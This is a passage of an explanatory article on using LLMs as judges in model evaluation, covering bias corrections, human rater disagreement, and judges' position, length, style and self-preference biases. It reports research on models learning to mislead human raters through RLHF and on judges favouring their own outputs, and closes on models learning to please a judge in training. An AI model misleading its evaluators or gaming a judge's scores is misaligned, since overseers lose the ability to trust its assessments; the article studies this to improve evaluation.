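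The company could also skip the judge and have the nurses mark a random sample of 200 of the model's answers. The plain average would be accurate to within about 6 points, slightly better than the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues found that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before this correction can beat human marking alone, even in the most favorable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

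The formula is more attractive when a company can reuse the calibration set. The correction still holds when a new model gives many more good answers than the old one, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It assumes that the human verdicts are correct, so unclear human labels make it wrong.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

Reusing a calibration set is risky if the judge is more likely to miss one model's mistakes than another's. Suppose a third model also has a true pass rate of 68%, but it writes bad advice so smoothly that the judge catches only half of it. Its raw pass rate is 81%. Correcting it with the old specificity of 0.70 gives 78%, so the company would rank it above the model at 77%, even though that model is actually 9 points better.

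Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with biology questions that have known answers. Gemma 3, a model from Google, was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
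| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, still with high confidence. Using separate error rates avoided that mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Gemma's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, so its raw score would differ by just 9 points between a set of answers that were all wrong and a set that were all right. With so narrow a range, the formula greatly magnifies any error in its inputs.

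Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, and checking whether it differs between models before sharing a calibration set. But that check requires human labels for every model, so sharing the set saves less labelling. The check can also miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates did not clearly differ between the two models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically level.

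### Prediction-powered inference

Another correction also works for scores on a scale. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, uses labels from the model under test and corrects the average directly:

> judge's mean score on all the answers + mean of (human score − judge score) on the labeled answers

Suppose a judge scores 2,000 answers from one model and gives them an average of 7.4 out of 10. A nurse and the judge both score another 100 answers chosen at random, and the nurse's scores are 0.6 points lower on average. The estimate of the average the nurse would give is 7.4 − 0.6, or 6.8.

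The judge helps more when the gap between its scores and the nurse's varies less. Suppose the judge's scores and the nurse's scores each have a standard deviation of 2.0, and the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the corrected average is √(2.0²/2,000 + 1.5²/100), or about 0.157. The nurse's 100 scores alone would have a standard error of 2.0/√100, or 0.2. Without the judge, the nurse would have to score about 163 answers to reach 0.157.

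Judging more answers hardly helps after that. Even with unlimited judged answers, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 178 labels alone, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 measured gaps. A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the gap had a standard deviation of 2.5, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 62 labels, and the company would do better to ignore the judge and use its 100 labels alone.

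A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its scores follow the human ones less closely. With the best weight, the 100 labels in the first example are worth about 197. PPI++ also works well for pass/fail verdicts. If the nurses marked 200 random answers from the model with a true pass rate of 77%, PPI++ would make their labels worth about 350. The pass-rate formula, with its balanced calibration set, makes 200 labels worth only about 160. The pass-rate formula is better when the labels come from an older collection with a different share of good answers, because prediction-powered inference is then biased.

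A bad judge can also make PPI++ inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, which is outside that interval.

Arawjo applies the same idea to significance tests, which researchers use to decide whether a difference is real. Tests on raw judge scores too often detect differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of this error is highest when the judge agrees with people almost perfectly. This is probably because a very consistent judge repeats the same small bias throughout, and with little random variation to obscure it, the bias looks like a real difference between models.

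Arawjo's free software, evalstats, makes the correction automatically and requires at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. In the nurse example, the squared correlation is 0.52.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these corrections. With pass/fail verdicts, a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. They also showed that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. In that case, 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give at most the precision of 200 human labels alone, so the judge saves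 at most half of the human labeling, however many answers it scores.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- People and the judge both give pass/fail verdicts.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives a good answer.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The correction has no bias for any model, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

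For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give a probability instead of a plain verdict.

The saving in labels can be much smaller than half. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are good. The judge fails ten of the good ones and passes ten of the bad ones, so its pass rate is exactly right and it agrees with people 80% of the time. But its verdicts have a correlation of 0.375 with people's, so combining them with 100 human labels gives at most the precision of 116 human labels alone. A company that has only the 100 human labels doesn't know that the judge's mistakes cancel out, and finding out takes nearly as many labels as measuring the pass rate directly.

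Dorner and colleagues calculated how far an LLM judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed to evaluate a model. On MT-Bench votes, with GPT-4 as the judge, the largest possible reduction was close to half for some models but never reached it. On multiple-choice questions, it exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

The limit matters less for open-ended answers if judging them is easier than writing them, and supporters of expert rubrics can reasonably argue that a rubric makes it easier. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four times the value of the labels. But even an accurate judge may save few human labels. When two evenly matched models are compared, each wins about half the time. Most judges agree with people more often than that, so the limit of two doesn't apply. Yet if a judge agrees with people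 on 70% of those comparisons and doesn't favor either model, the correlation between its verdicts and theirs is 0.4, and adding the judge makes 100 human votes worth at most 119. The judge would need about 85% agreement to double the value of the votes.

People can also use a judge's scores to choose which answers to label. The limit doesn't cover this use, because the sample is no longer purely random. For example, the company could sort answers into low, middle and high groups by the judge's score and have a nurse read some from each. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample grouped this way, and adding a further correction only if it improves the result enough to be worthwhile.

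*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses a judge similarly to check whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. People label only cases where the two versions differ, using the judge to prioritize the most suspicious ones. Every differing case must have some chance of being selected, and cases must be selected before anyone sees their human labels. Under those conditions, a bad judge wastes labels but can't invalidate the conclusion. The method saves the most labels when the two versions often give identical outputs, which is common in sorting tasks but rare when they write free-text advice.

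## What agreement with humans shows when humans disagree

Correcting a judge's scores against human labels makes sense only if the labels are trustworthy. The other three positions also depend on human verdicts, whether from website visitors, close readers or the physicians behind a rubric. Yet people often disagree about open-ended answers, and how far their verdicts can be trusted depends on why they disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two large collections of human comparisons between chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

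### Why people disagree

Suppose a reply to the driving question suggests taking the bus, and two nurses disagree about it. One of them may have made an error by missing the line about the father living on a farm, and pointing to the line should settle the disagreement. Or both may have read everything but hold different values, with one caring more about the father's independence and the other about the people he might hit. More reading won't change that. Or they may have to mark whether the reply is "supportive" on a form that doesn't specify whether it should support the father or his daughter. Each nurse might then find both verdicts reasonable and tick one only because the form requires it.

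Zhang and colleagues classified samples of the disagreements by hand. One disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages overlap:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

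For example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and neither length is wrong. The last row covers mistakes that some raters missed or minded less than others did.

People can also agree on an answer's individual attributes and still choose different winners, because they weigh those attributes differently. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters compared 21 pairs of answers that the researchers had selected because people disagreed about them. The raters agreed on individual attributes 92.8% of the time, but on the overall winner 57.6% of the time.

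Differences in standards can be just as consistent. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts rated AI responses on a five-point scale, and the average ratings of the most lenient and the strictest expert were more than half a point apart. According to the paper, averaging such ratings gives a midpoint that reflects no expert's judgment.

People sometimes disagree with their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their choices between pairs of answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every choice had been equally uncertain, that would mean each person picked their usual favorite 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a judge that always picked each person's usual favorite would then match only 80% of their choices.

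Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference, because people who have no opinion still fill in the form. When they removed the least consistent raters from a dataset, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, though some narrow majorities would flip whichever raters were removed. Even consistent raters may be answering different questions, because one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting.

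### Mistakes that human raters make

Confident wording can hide errors. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without telling the crowd workers who marked errors in the answers. The researchers then carefully checked a sample. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because better answers sound more assertive.

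Training on human preferences can make this worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that people given 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer approved more wrong answers from models trained this way. False positives rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming tasks. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) already treats the effect of tone as established. Its experiment randomly varied words such as "might" and "definitely" to separate the effect of tone from that of an actual error.

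Comparing a judge with experts can count the experts' mistakes against the judge. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, agreement among experts checking factual claims was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39). A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. It would therefore have been unfair to count every disagreement as the judge's mistake, but the 60% includes ambiguous claims, so it doesn't show how often the judge was right.

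### The agreement ceiling

Suppose a share *p* of people prefer answer A and the rest prefer B. Two people chosen at random both prefer A with probability *p*² and both prefer B with probability (1 − *p*)², so they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* is at least one half, a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random person with probability *p*.

| People who prefer A | Two people agree | Majority-picking judge agrees with a person |
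|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The judge's lead is p − p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to (2p − 1)(1 − p). It disappears when people are evenly split or unanimous, and is largest, at 12.5 points, when three quarters of them prefer A. A nurse could get the same lead by guessing what most people would choose instead of giving a personal opinion, so the judge doesn't need better judgment than a careful person to get it.

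The highest rate at which a judge can agree with people is p, the share of people who pick the majority answer. Two people usually agree with each other less often than that, so a judge can exceed their agreement rate and still be below the ceiling. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that well-prompted LLM judges are at or above the ceiling set by human agreement. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people was 85%, compared with 81% between two people. But if every question split people in the same proportion, a judge that always picked the majority answer would reach 89%.

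Matching the rate at which people agree with one another is also easier than it sounds. If a share p of people pick the majority's answer and a judge picks it with probability q, the judge agrees with a random person with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This equals the rate at which two people agree when q = p. If p is 0.75, a judge could give the minority's answer to a quarter of the questions and still match that rate.

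*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) shows that an LLM judge's lead over individual people can be modest. A GPT-5 judge's ratings followed the group's average more closely than those of 29 of the 36 people, but the average of two randomly chosen people's ratings did about as well. Adding more people improved the result substantially, while adding more LLM judges helped only a little.

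Ties can also make a model seem to agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and human raters gave the same verdict in 65% of comparisons between research ideas, while two people did so in 44%. But the model and the humans avoided opposite verdicts in 92.7% of comparisons, and two people did so in 90%. Most of the model's apparent lead therefore came from comparisons in which only one of the two raters declared a tie.

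A fairer test compares each person with the median of the other raters, just as a model is compared with the raters' median. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) did this with ratings of short texts about software. On how well a message explains the reason for a code change, the researchers compared each of six raters with the median of the other five, and the humans scored 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha. GPT-4 scored 0.75 against the median of all six. That seems better than the humans if it is compared with the raters' agreement with one another, which was 0.69, but a median smooths out individual quirks and so is easier to match than another person's rating. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on the same messages, so newer models didn't close the gap.

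Judges can look especially good on the items that people dispute most. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends examining these items separately, because one overall correlation can hide how a judge behaves where human labels are uncertain. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while the human raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. In a further comparison, He and colleagues treated one of the three raters as the judge and counted a summary as disputed if the other two disagreed. This human judge had a lead of 0.39 to 0.48 over those two raters, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. The two raters did badly because the researchers had selected summaries on which those two disagreed, so any judge whose ratings were not used in the selection would have an advantage.

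### When more than one verdict is acceptable

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call it *rating indeterminacy* when a single rater could find several verdicts reasonable. They compare two ways of asking for a rating. In a *forced choice*, the rater must pick one option, while in a *response set*, the rater can tick every option that could reasonably apply.

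Suppose nurses decide whether 100 replies to the driving question are harsh. Sixty clearly aren't, ten clearly are, and 30 could be read either way. When the nurses have to choose, they call those 30 not harsh. Judge 1 identifies both readings of the 30 but calls them harsh when it has to choose. Judge 2 identifies only the reading that isn't harsh for each of the 30, and also gets five of the clear cases wrong.

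| Judge | Forced choices that match the nurses' | Response sets that match the nurses' |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 70 | 100 |
| Judge 2 | 95 | 65 |

The usual test would select Judge 2. But if the company wants to hold back every reply that someone could reasonably find harsh, Judge 2 would let all 30 doubtful replies through. The company could identify them using Judge 1's response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues compared several agreement measures for choosing a judge from nine commercial models, using 11 rating tasks that included toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. They then checked how well each chosen judge filtered out unwanted answers and estimated how common a property was. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. On toxicity, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but second to last by forced choice.

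The 31% rests partly on assumptions. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate their response sets. They varied how often a rater who had picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they had measured for the models. For fluency, that rate ran from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models. The true rate for people is unknown and can't be worked out from the forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues prove that many patterns of response sets fit the same forced choices, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when in doubt.

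The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If forced-choice ratings have already been collected, people can give both a forced choice and a response set for a small sample of items. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as well as complete response sets did.

### Judging for a majority, a spread or a group

Someone also has to decide whose verdict the judge should predict. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose ratings train chatbots, and the same roles apply to evaluation. Raters may stand in for the designers, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the public.

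Predicting the majority works well for factual questions, where independent mistakes tend to cancel out. It also works for a company that wants raters to apply its own policy, since disagreement is then mostly noise. It works badly when the minority's view matters, because the majority could call a reply kind even if 40% of families would find it cruel.

Coyne recommends keeping the percentages when the aim is to learn a community's standards. Low agreement isn't a fault in that case, because the researcher wants to measure the range of views. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) defines the target as the share of raters who gave each score, and adjusts a judge so that its probabilities for the scores match those shares. Ordinary judges tend to pick a clear winner even when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that this unfairly penalizes models that ask for clarification when a request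 is unclear.

Predicting how people's ratings will be spread requires many ratings. If people are split 60–40, four raters will all agree about 16% of the time. Even with 25 ratings per item, as in the Infinity-Chat dataset, the standard error of each side's share is about 10 percentage points. AI judges may also be wrong about where people will differ. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI that assessed reviews of scientific papers sometimes confidently predicted that two experts would agree when they didn't, and predicted disagreement where the experts shared a professional standard.

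Judging for a named group makes sense when an answer is meant for particular users, or when only some people are qualified to assess it. Using a larger model as the judge doesn't remove the differences between groups. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* tested six sizes of one model on 1,600 summaries. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its average correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but barely changed its correlation with crowd workers, which was 0.04 for the largest model.

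### How the four positions respond

People can accept all this and still defend replacing most human rating with LLM judges. A developer choosing one default answer for a million users often wants the one most of them prefer, and a judge that predicts that answer is useful even if it has no special insight.

Supporters of close reading reply that readers who disagree can use their notes to find out why. Doing this before they see the judge's verdict is safer, because people may defer to the verdict, and a change of mind may then be either a correction or a new mistake. When experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reconsidered their disagreements with a model, they adopted its verdict more often on questions outside their exact specialty. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in AI ratings of teaching videos.

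People who favor expert rubrics can cite *JudgeProfile*. If people see the same qualities but weigh them differently, a rubric can set the weights in advance. But choosing the weights is itself a value judgment, and people can still disagree about how to apply the criteria, as the HealthBench physicians did.

Those who treat the judge as an instrument see random disagreement as one more quantity to estimate. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) offers a practical way to estimate the ceiling that noisy human ratings put on even a perfect judge, like the 85 on LMCA. The estimate can't show whether the researchers asked the right people. In the study of 1,600 summaries, the experts' average scores and the crowd workers' average scores were each reliable but almost unrelated to each other. Correcting the judge with either group's labels would move its scores toward that group's opinion, so the company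 has to choose between nurses and families before it collects labels.

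## Whether LLM judges reward length, style and their own writing

The company wants a judge that responds to the advice, whether its labels come from nurses or families. But a judge may also respond to things neither group meant to reward, such as the order of the replies or the number of bullet points. Google warns in its October 2026 guidance, as Lagonsin reports, that LLM judges can favor longer answers, change their verdicts when two options trade places, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and overrate answers from related models. Researchers first measured most of these faults in models that hardly anyone would use as a judge today, so the early figures need checking against newer ones.

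### The order of the answers

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, then asked three models to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, 23.8%. Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. Its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of this bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". The test was hard because both answers came from the same model, and even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart.

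The best current judges are much less affected by the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% on MT-Bench. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. They switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures may differ in normal use. Running a judge again with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal this bias, since Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly and was still the most biased of the 21 judges.

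The order of the answers matters more when the choice is difficult. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, the median judge changed its verdict on 17% of pairs when the order changed, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions and changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench, the harder set.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *JEV-as-a-Judge* and found that GPT-6 Astra's verdicts changed least when the two answers swapped places. Even JEV, a very cheap judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no explanation, reversed its verdict on only 95 of 1,850 pairs. Its confidence was below 90% in all but three of those cases, so low confidence is a useful sign that a verdict should be checked.

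Some older open models are far worse. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families picked a different winner on 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. A judge that tossed a coin each time would contradict itself on half the pairs, so a rate above 50% means that the judges were partly choosing by position.

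### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges reward padding, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list before the original, so that five items became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each judged the padded answer better 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

In ordinary use, length could still influence the judgments of GPT-4 and its successors. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, then compared the results with its own ordinary answers on AlpacaEval. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%.

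Their correction starts from a logistic model of the judge's preferences:

> chance that the judge prefers the model's answer = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. The model term is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is, and its effect levels off as the difference grows. Dubois and colleagues fit these terms to the judge's past verdicts, set the length term to zero, and average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions.

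Suppose that for one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2 and the length term is 0.6. The judge would then prefer the model's answer with probability logistic(0.4), or 60%. Setting the length term to zero lowers that probability to logistic(−0.2), or 45%, so the judge would be slightly more likely to prefer the other answer.

The correction assumes that the fair comparison is between answers of equal length, that the effects of length and quality can be added together, and that any credit the judge gives for length is undeserved. But a reply to the driving question may be longer because it explains what to do if the father refuses. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the correction removes some of the credit the model deserves.

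After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. But changing the length of answers can still influence the corrected win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits, whose corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested.

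Norman and colleagues suggest that the problem has largely gone away. For all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011, though they used a single set of instructions and warn against generalizing. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reached a different conclusion by comparing answers with versions about 2.8 times as long, where an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer version, minus the share on which it chose the shorter. Five models appear in both studies:

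| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Net preference for the longer version (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

A judge's preferences can evidently have almost no correlation with length across ordinary answers, even if the judge prefers a stretched version of the same answer. In ordinary answers, length varies with many other things, which can hide its effect. Soumik's test isolates length better, but some of the longer versions may have been clearer, and the test used only 50 pairs. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time, so they could recognize useful length.

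### Tone and formatting

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered one model's answers to the questions in Arena-Hard and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The benchmark score fell by very different amounts:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
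| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected a single fact. But a wrong fact can make an answer useless, and the judge's instructions listed correctness as a criterion. Feuer and colleagues also had four judges score style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness alongside an overall verdict. Across the models tested, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, since a judge may have raised the style score of an answer it rated highly overall.

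Formatting can affect a judge's choice even when the words are the same. Soumik gave judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's net preference for markdown was +0.76 and Claude Sonnet 4's was +0.68, but GPT-4o's was only +0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Most of these judges seem to favor formatting much more than people do, though two people are a small sample. For the family-advice test, the company can avoid the problem by removing the formatting before the judge sees the replies, as it did for the nurses.

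An elaborate style is harder to remove, and newer judges differ in how much it affects their accuracy. In the JEV study, Li and colleagues included pairs in which the wrong answer was written more elaborately. JEV was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra on these pairs, but within three points of it on ordinary preference comparisons. JEV's confidence was also a poorer guide to its mistakes on these pairs, so the company couldn't rely on low confidence to catch them.

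### A judge's own writing

Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a bias, because they had too little data and couldn't rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it, using news summaries by people and by three models. GPT-4 could pick out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and 500 examples raised both above 90% accuracy. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries.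 The pattern also held when the researchers trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. This supports the idea that recognition causes the preference but doesn't prove it.

A judge may vote for its own answer without being biased, either because that answer is better or because it can't tell which answer is better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations from bias. They kept only questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse one, then replaced it with another model's equally bad answer and asked the judge again. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers to mathematics problems a 54% chance of winning, and other models' wrong answers about 34%. Only the difference of about 20 points counts as self-preference, and Llama 3.2 3B showed none by this measure.

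Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was clearest in instruction following, translation and general-knowledge questions, and it was still strong in some larger models, including several from the Qwen family. The judges were mostly older models.

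Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality in another way, by comparing how much support the same model's answers received from different judges. Gemma's answers won 54.3% of the support from a Gemma judge and 45.9% from the other three judges, a difference of 8.4 points. Across the four families the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7, even though no judge evaluated its own answers, only those of a related model. A simpler comparison, between how each judge treated its own family and how it treated the others, misleadingly made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

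Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, each word of an answer from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge as a word from another family, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. Labels can also affect scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared in a task without right answers when the judges weren't told who had made each choice. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. It is therefore worth removing names from answers, although this can't remove a familiar style.

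A rubric leaves a model less room to favor its own answers but doesn't eliminate the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* examined HealthBench criteria that a panel of models from five families judged unmet. GPT-5 was about 1.5 times as likely to credit its own answers with meeting those criteria as it was to credit Claude Sonnet's. In Epoch AI's November tests, models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

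### Whether a bias changes the ranking

Defenders of LLM judges point out that people also like long, polished answers. AlpacaEval at first didn't correct for length and style because the human raters in its data had similar tastes. A judge meant to predict people's preferences should arguably share them. Defenders also argue that a bias affecting every model equally doesn't change which one comes out ahead.

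This defense mostly works against order effects, because shuffling the order spreads the errors evenly over both models. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on 60% of questions, and a judge picks the first answer on 30% of pairs but otherwise agrees with them. With the order shuffled, X still wins 57% of the time. If the program always showed X second, X would win only 42% and appear worse. Running each comparison in both orders also prevents this, though it requires twice as many judgments. But pairs on which the judge's two verdicts conflict become ties, so a judge as unstable as those in the panel of older open models leaves little information for ranking.

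Answer length affected AlpacaEval rankings. With ordinary prompts, Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 both had win rates of about 16%. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its win rate to 24.4%. When Dubois and colleagues applied their correction for length to the whole leaderboard, that version of GPT-4 rose 20 places and an open model called Guanaco 13B fell 12. Open models trained on preferences were among those that lost most, perhaps because their developers had been optimizing for the leaderboard.

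Removing the effect of length raised the leaderboard's correlation with Arena ratings, although the evidence for that improvement is fairly weak (p = 0.07). If Arena voters had favored longer answers as much as the judge did, the correlation should have fallen, so this result also weakens the argument that the judge's preference only reflected human taste.

Whether a judge's preference for its own writing changes a ranking depends on how close the models are. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three produced the same order. Mistral Large did favor itself. It was 8 points behind Claude 3 Opus when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 15 points behind when Claude 3 Opus judged, but only 2 points behind when it judged itself. If the two models had been slightly closer, Mistral Large would have ranked itself above Claude 3 Opus.

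*GAUGE* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer judges that rated AI agents on a seven-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. The comparison can't show which judge was biased, since GPT-5.5 might have scored Claude agents too low. The scores were therefore unsafe to compare across judges, but the rank agreement was still 0.92.

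Gaps on leaderboards are often much smaller than these. In one AlpacaEval top ten, the median gap between neighbors was 1.09 points, and the average family effect that Awuni and colleagues measured was larger than eight of the nine gaps. Changing which families were on their panel changed the result of 18.5% of individual comparisons. A recent judge can still get the order wrong. In the clinical study, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers and ranked the tools quite differently from the specialists. A company comparing a Claude model with a GPT model should at least check whether a judge from a third family picks the same winner.

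### When models learn to please the judge

Developers also use judges' scores to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model typically writes several answers to the same question, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones. If the answers are equally good, any difference in score comes from the judge's errors and biases. A judge's preference that changes a few verdicts in a test can therefore influence training thousands of times, always in the same direction.

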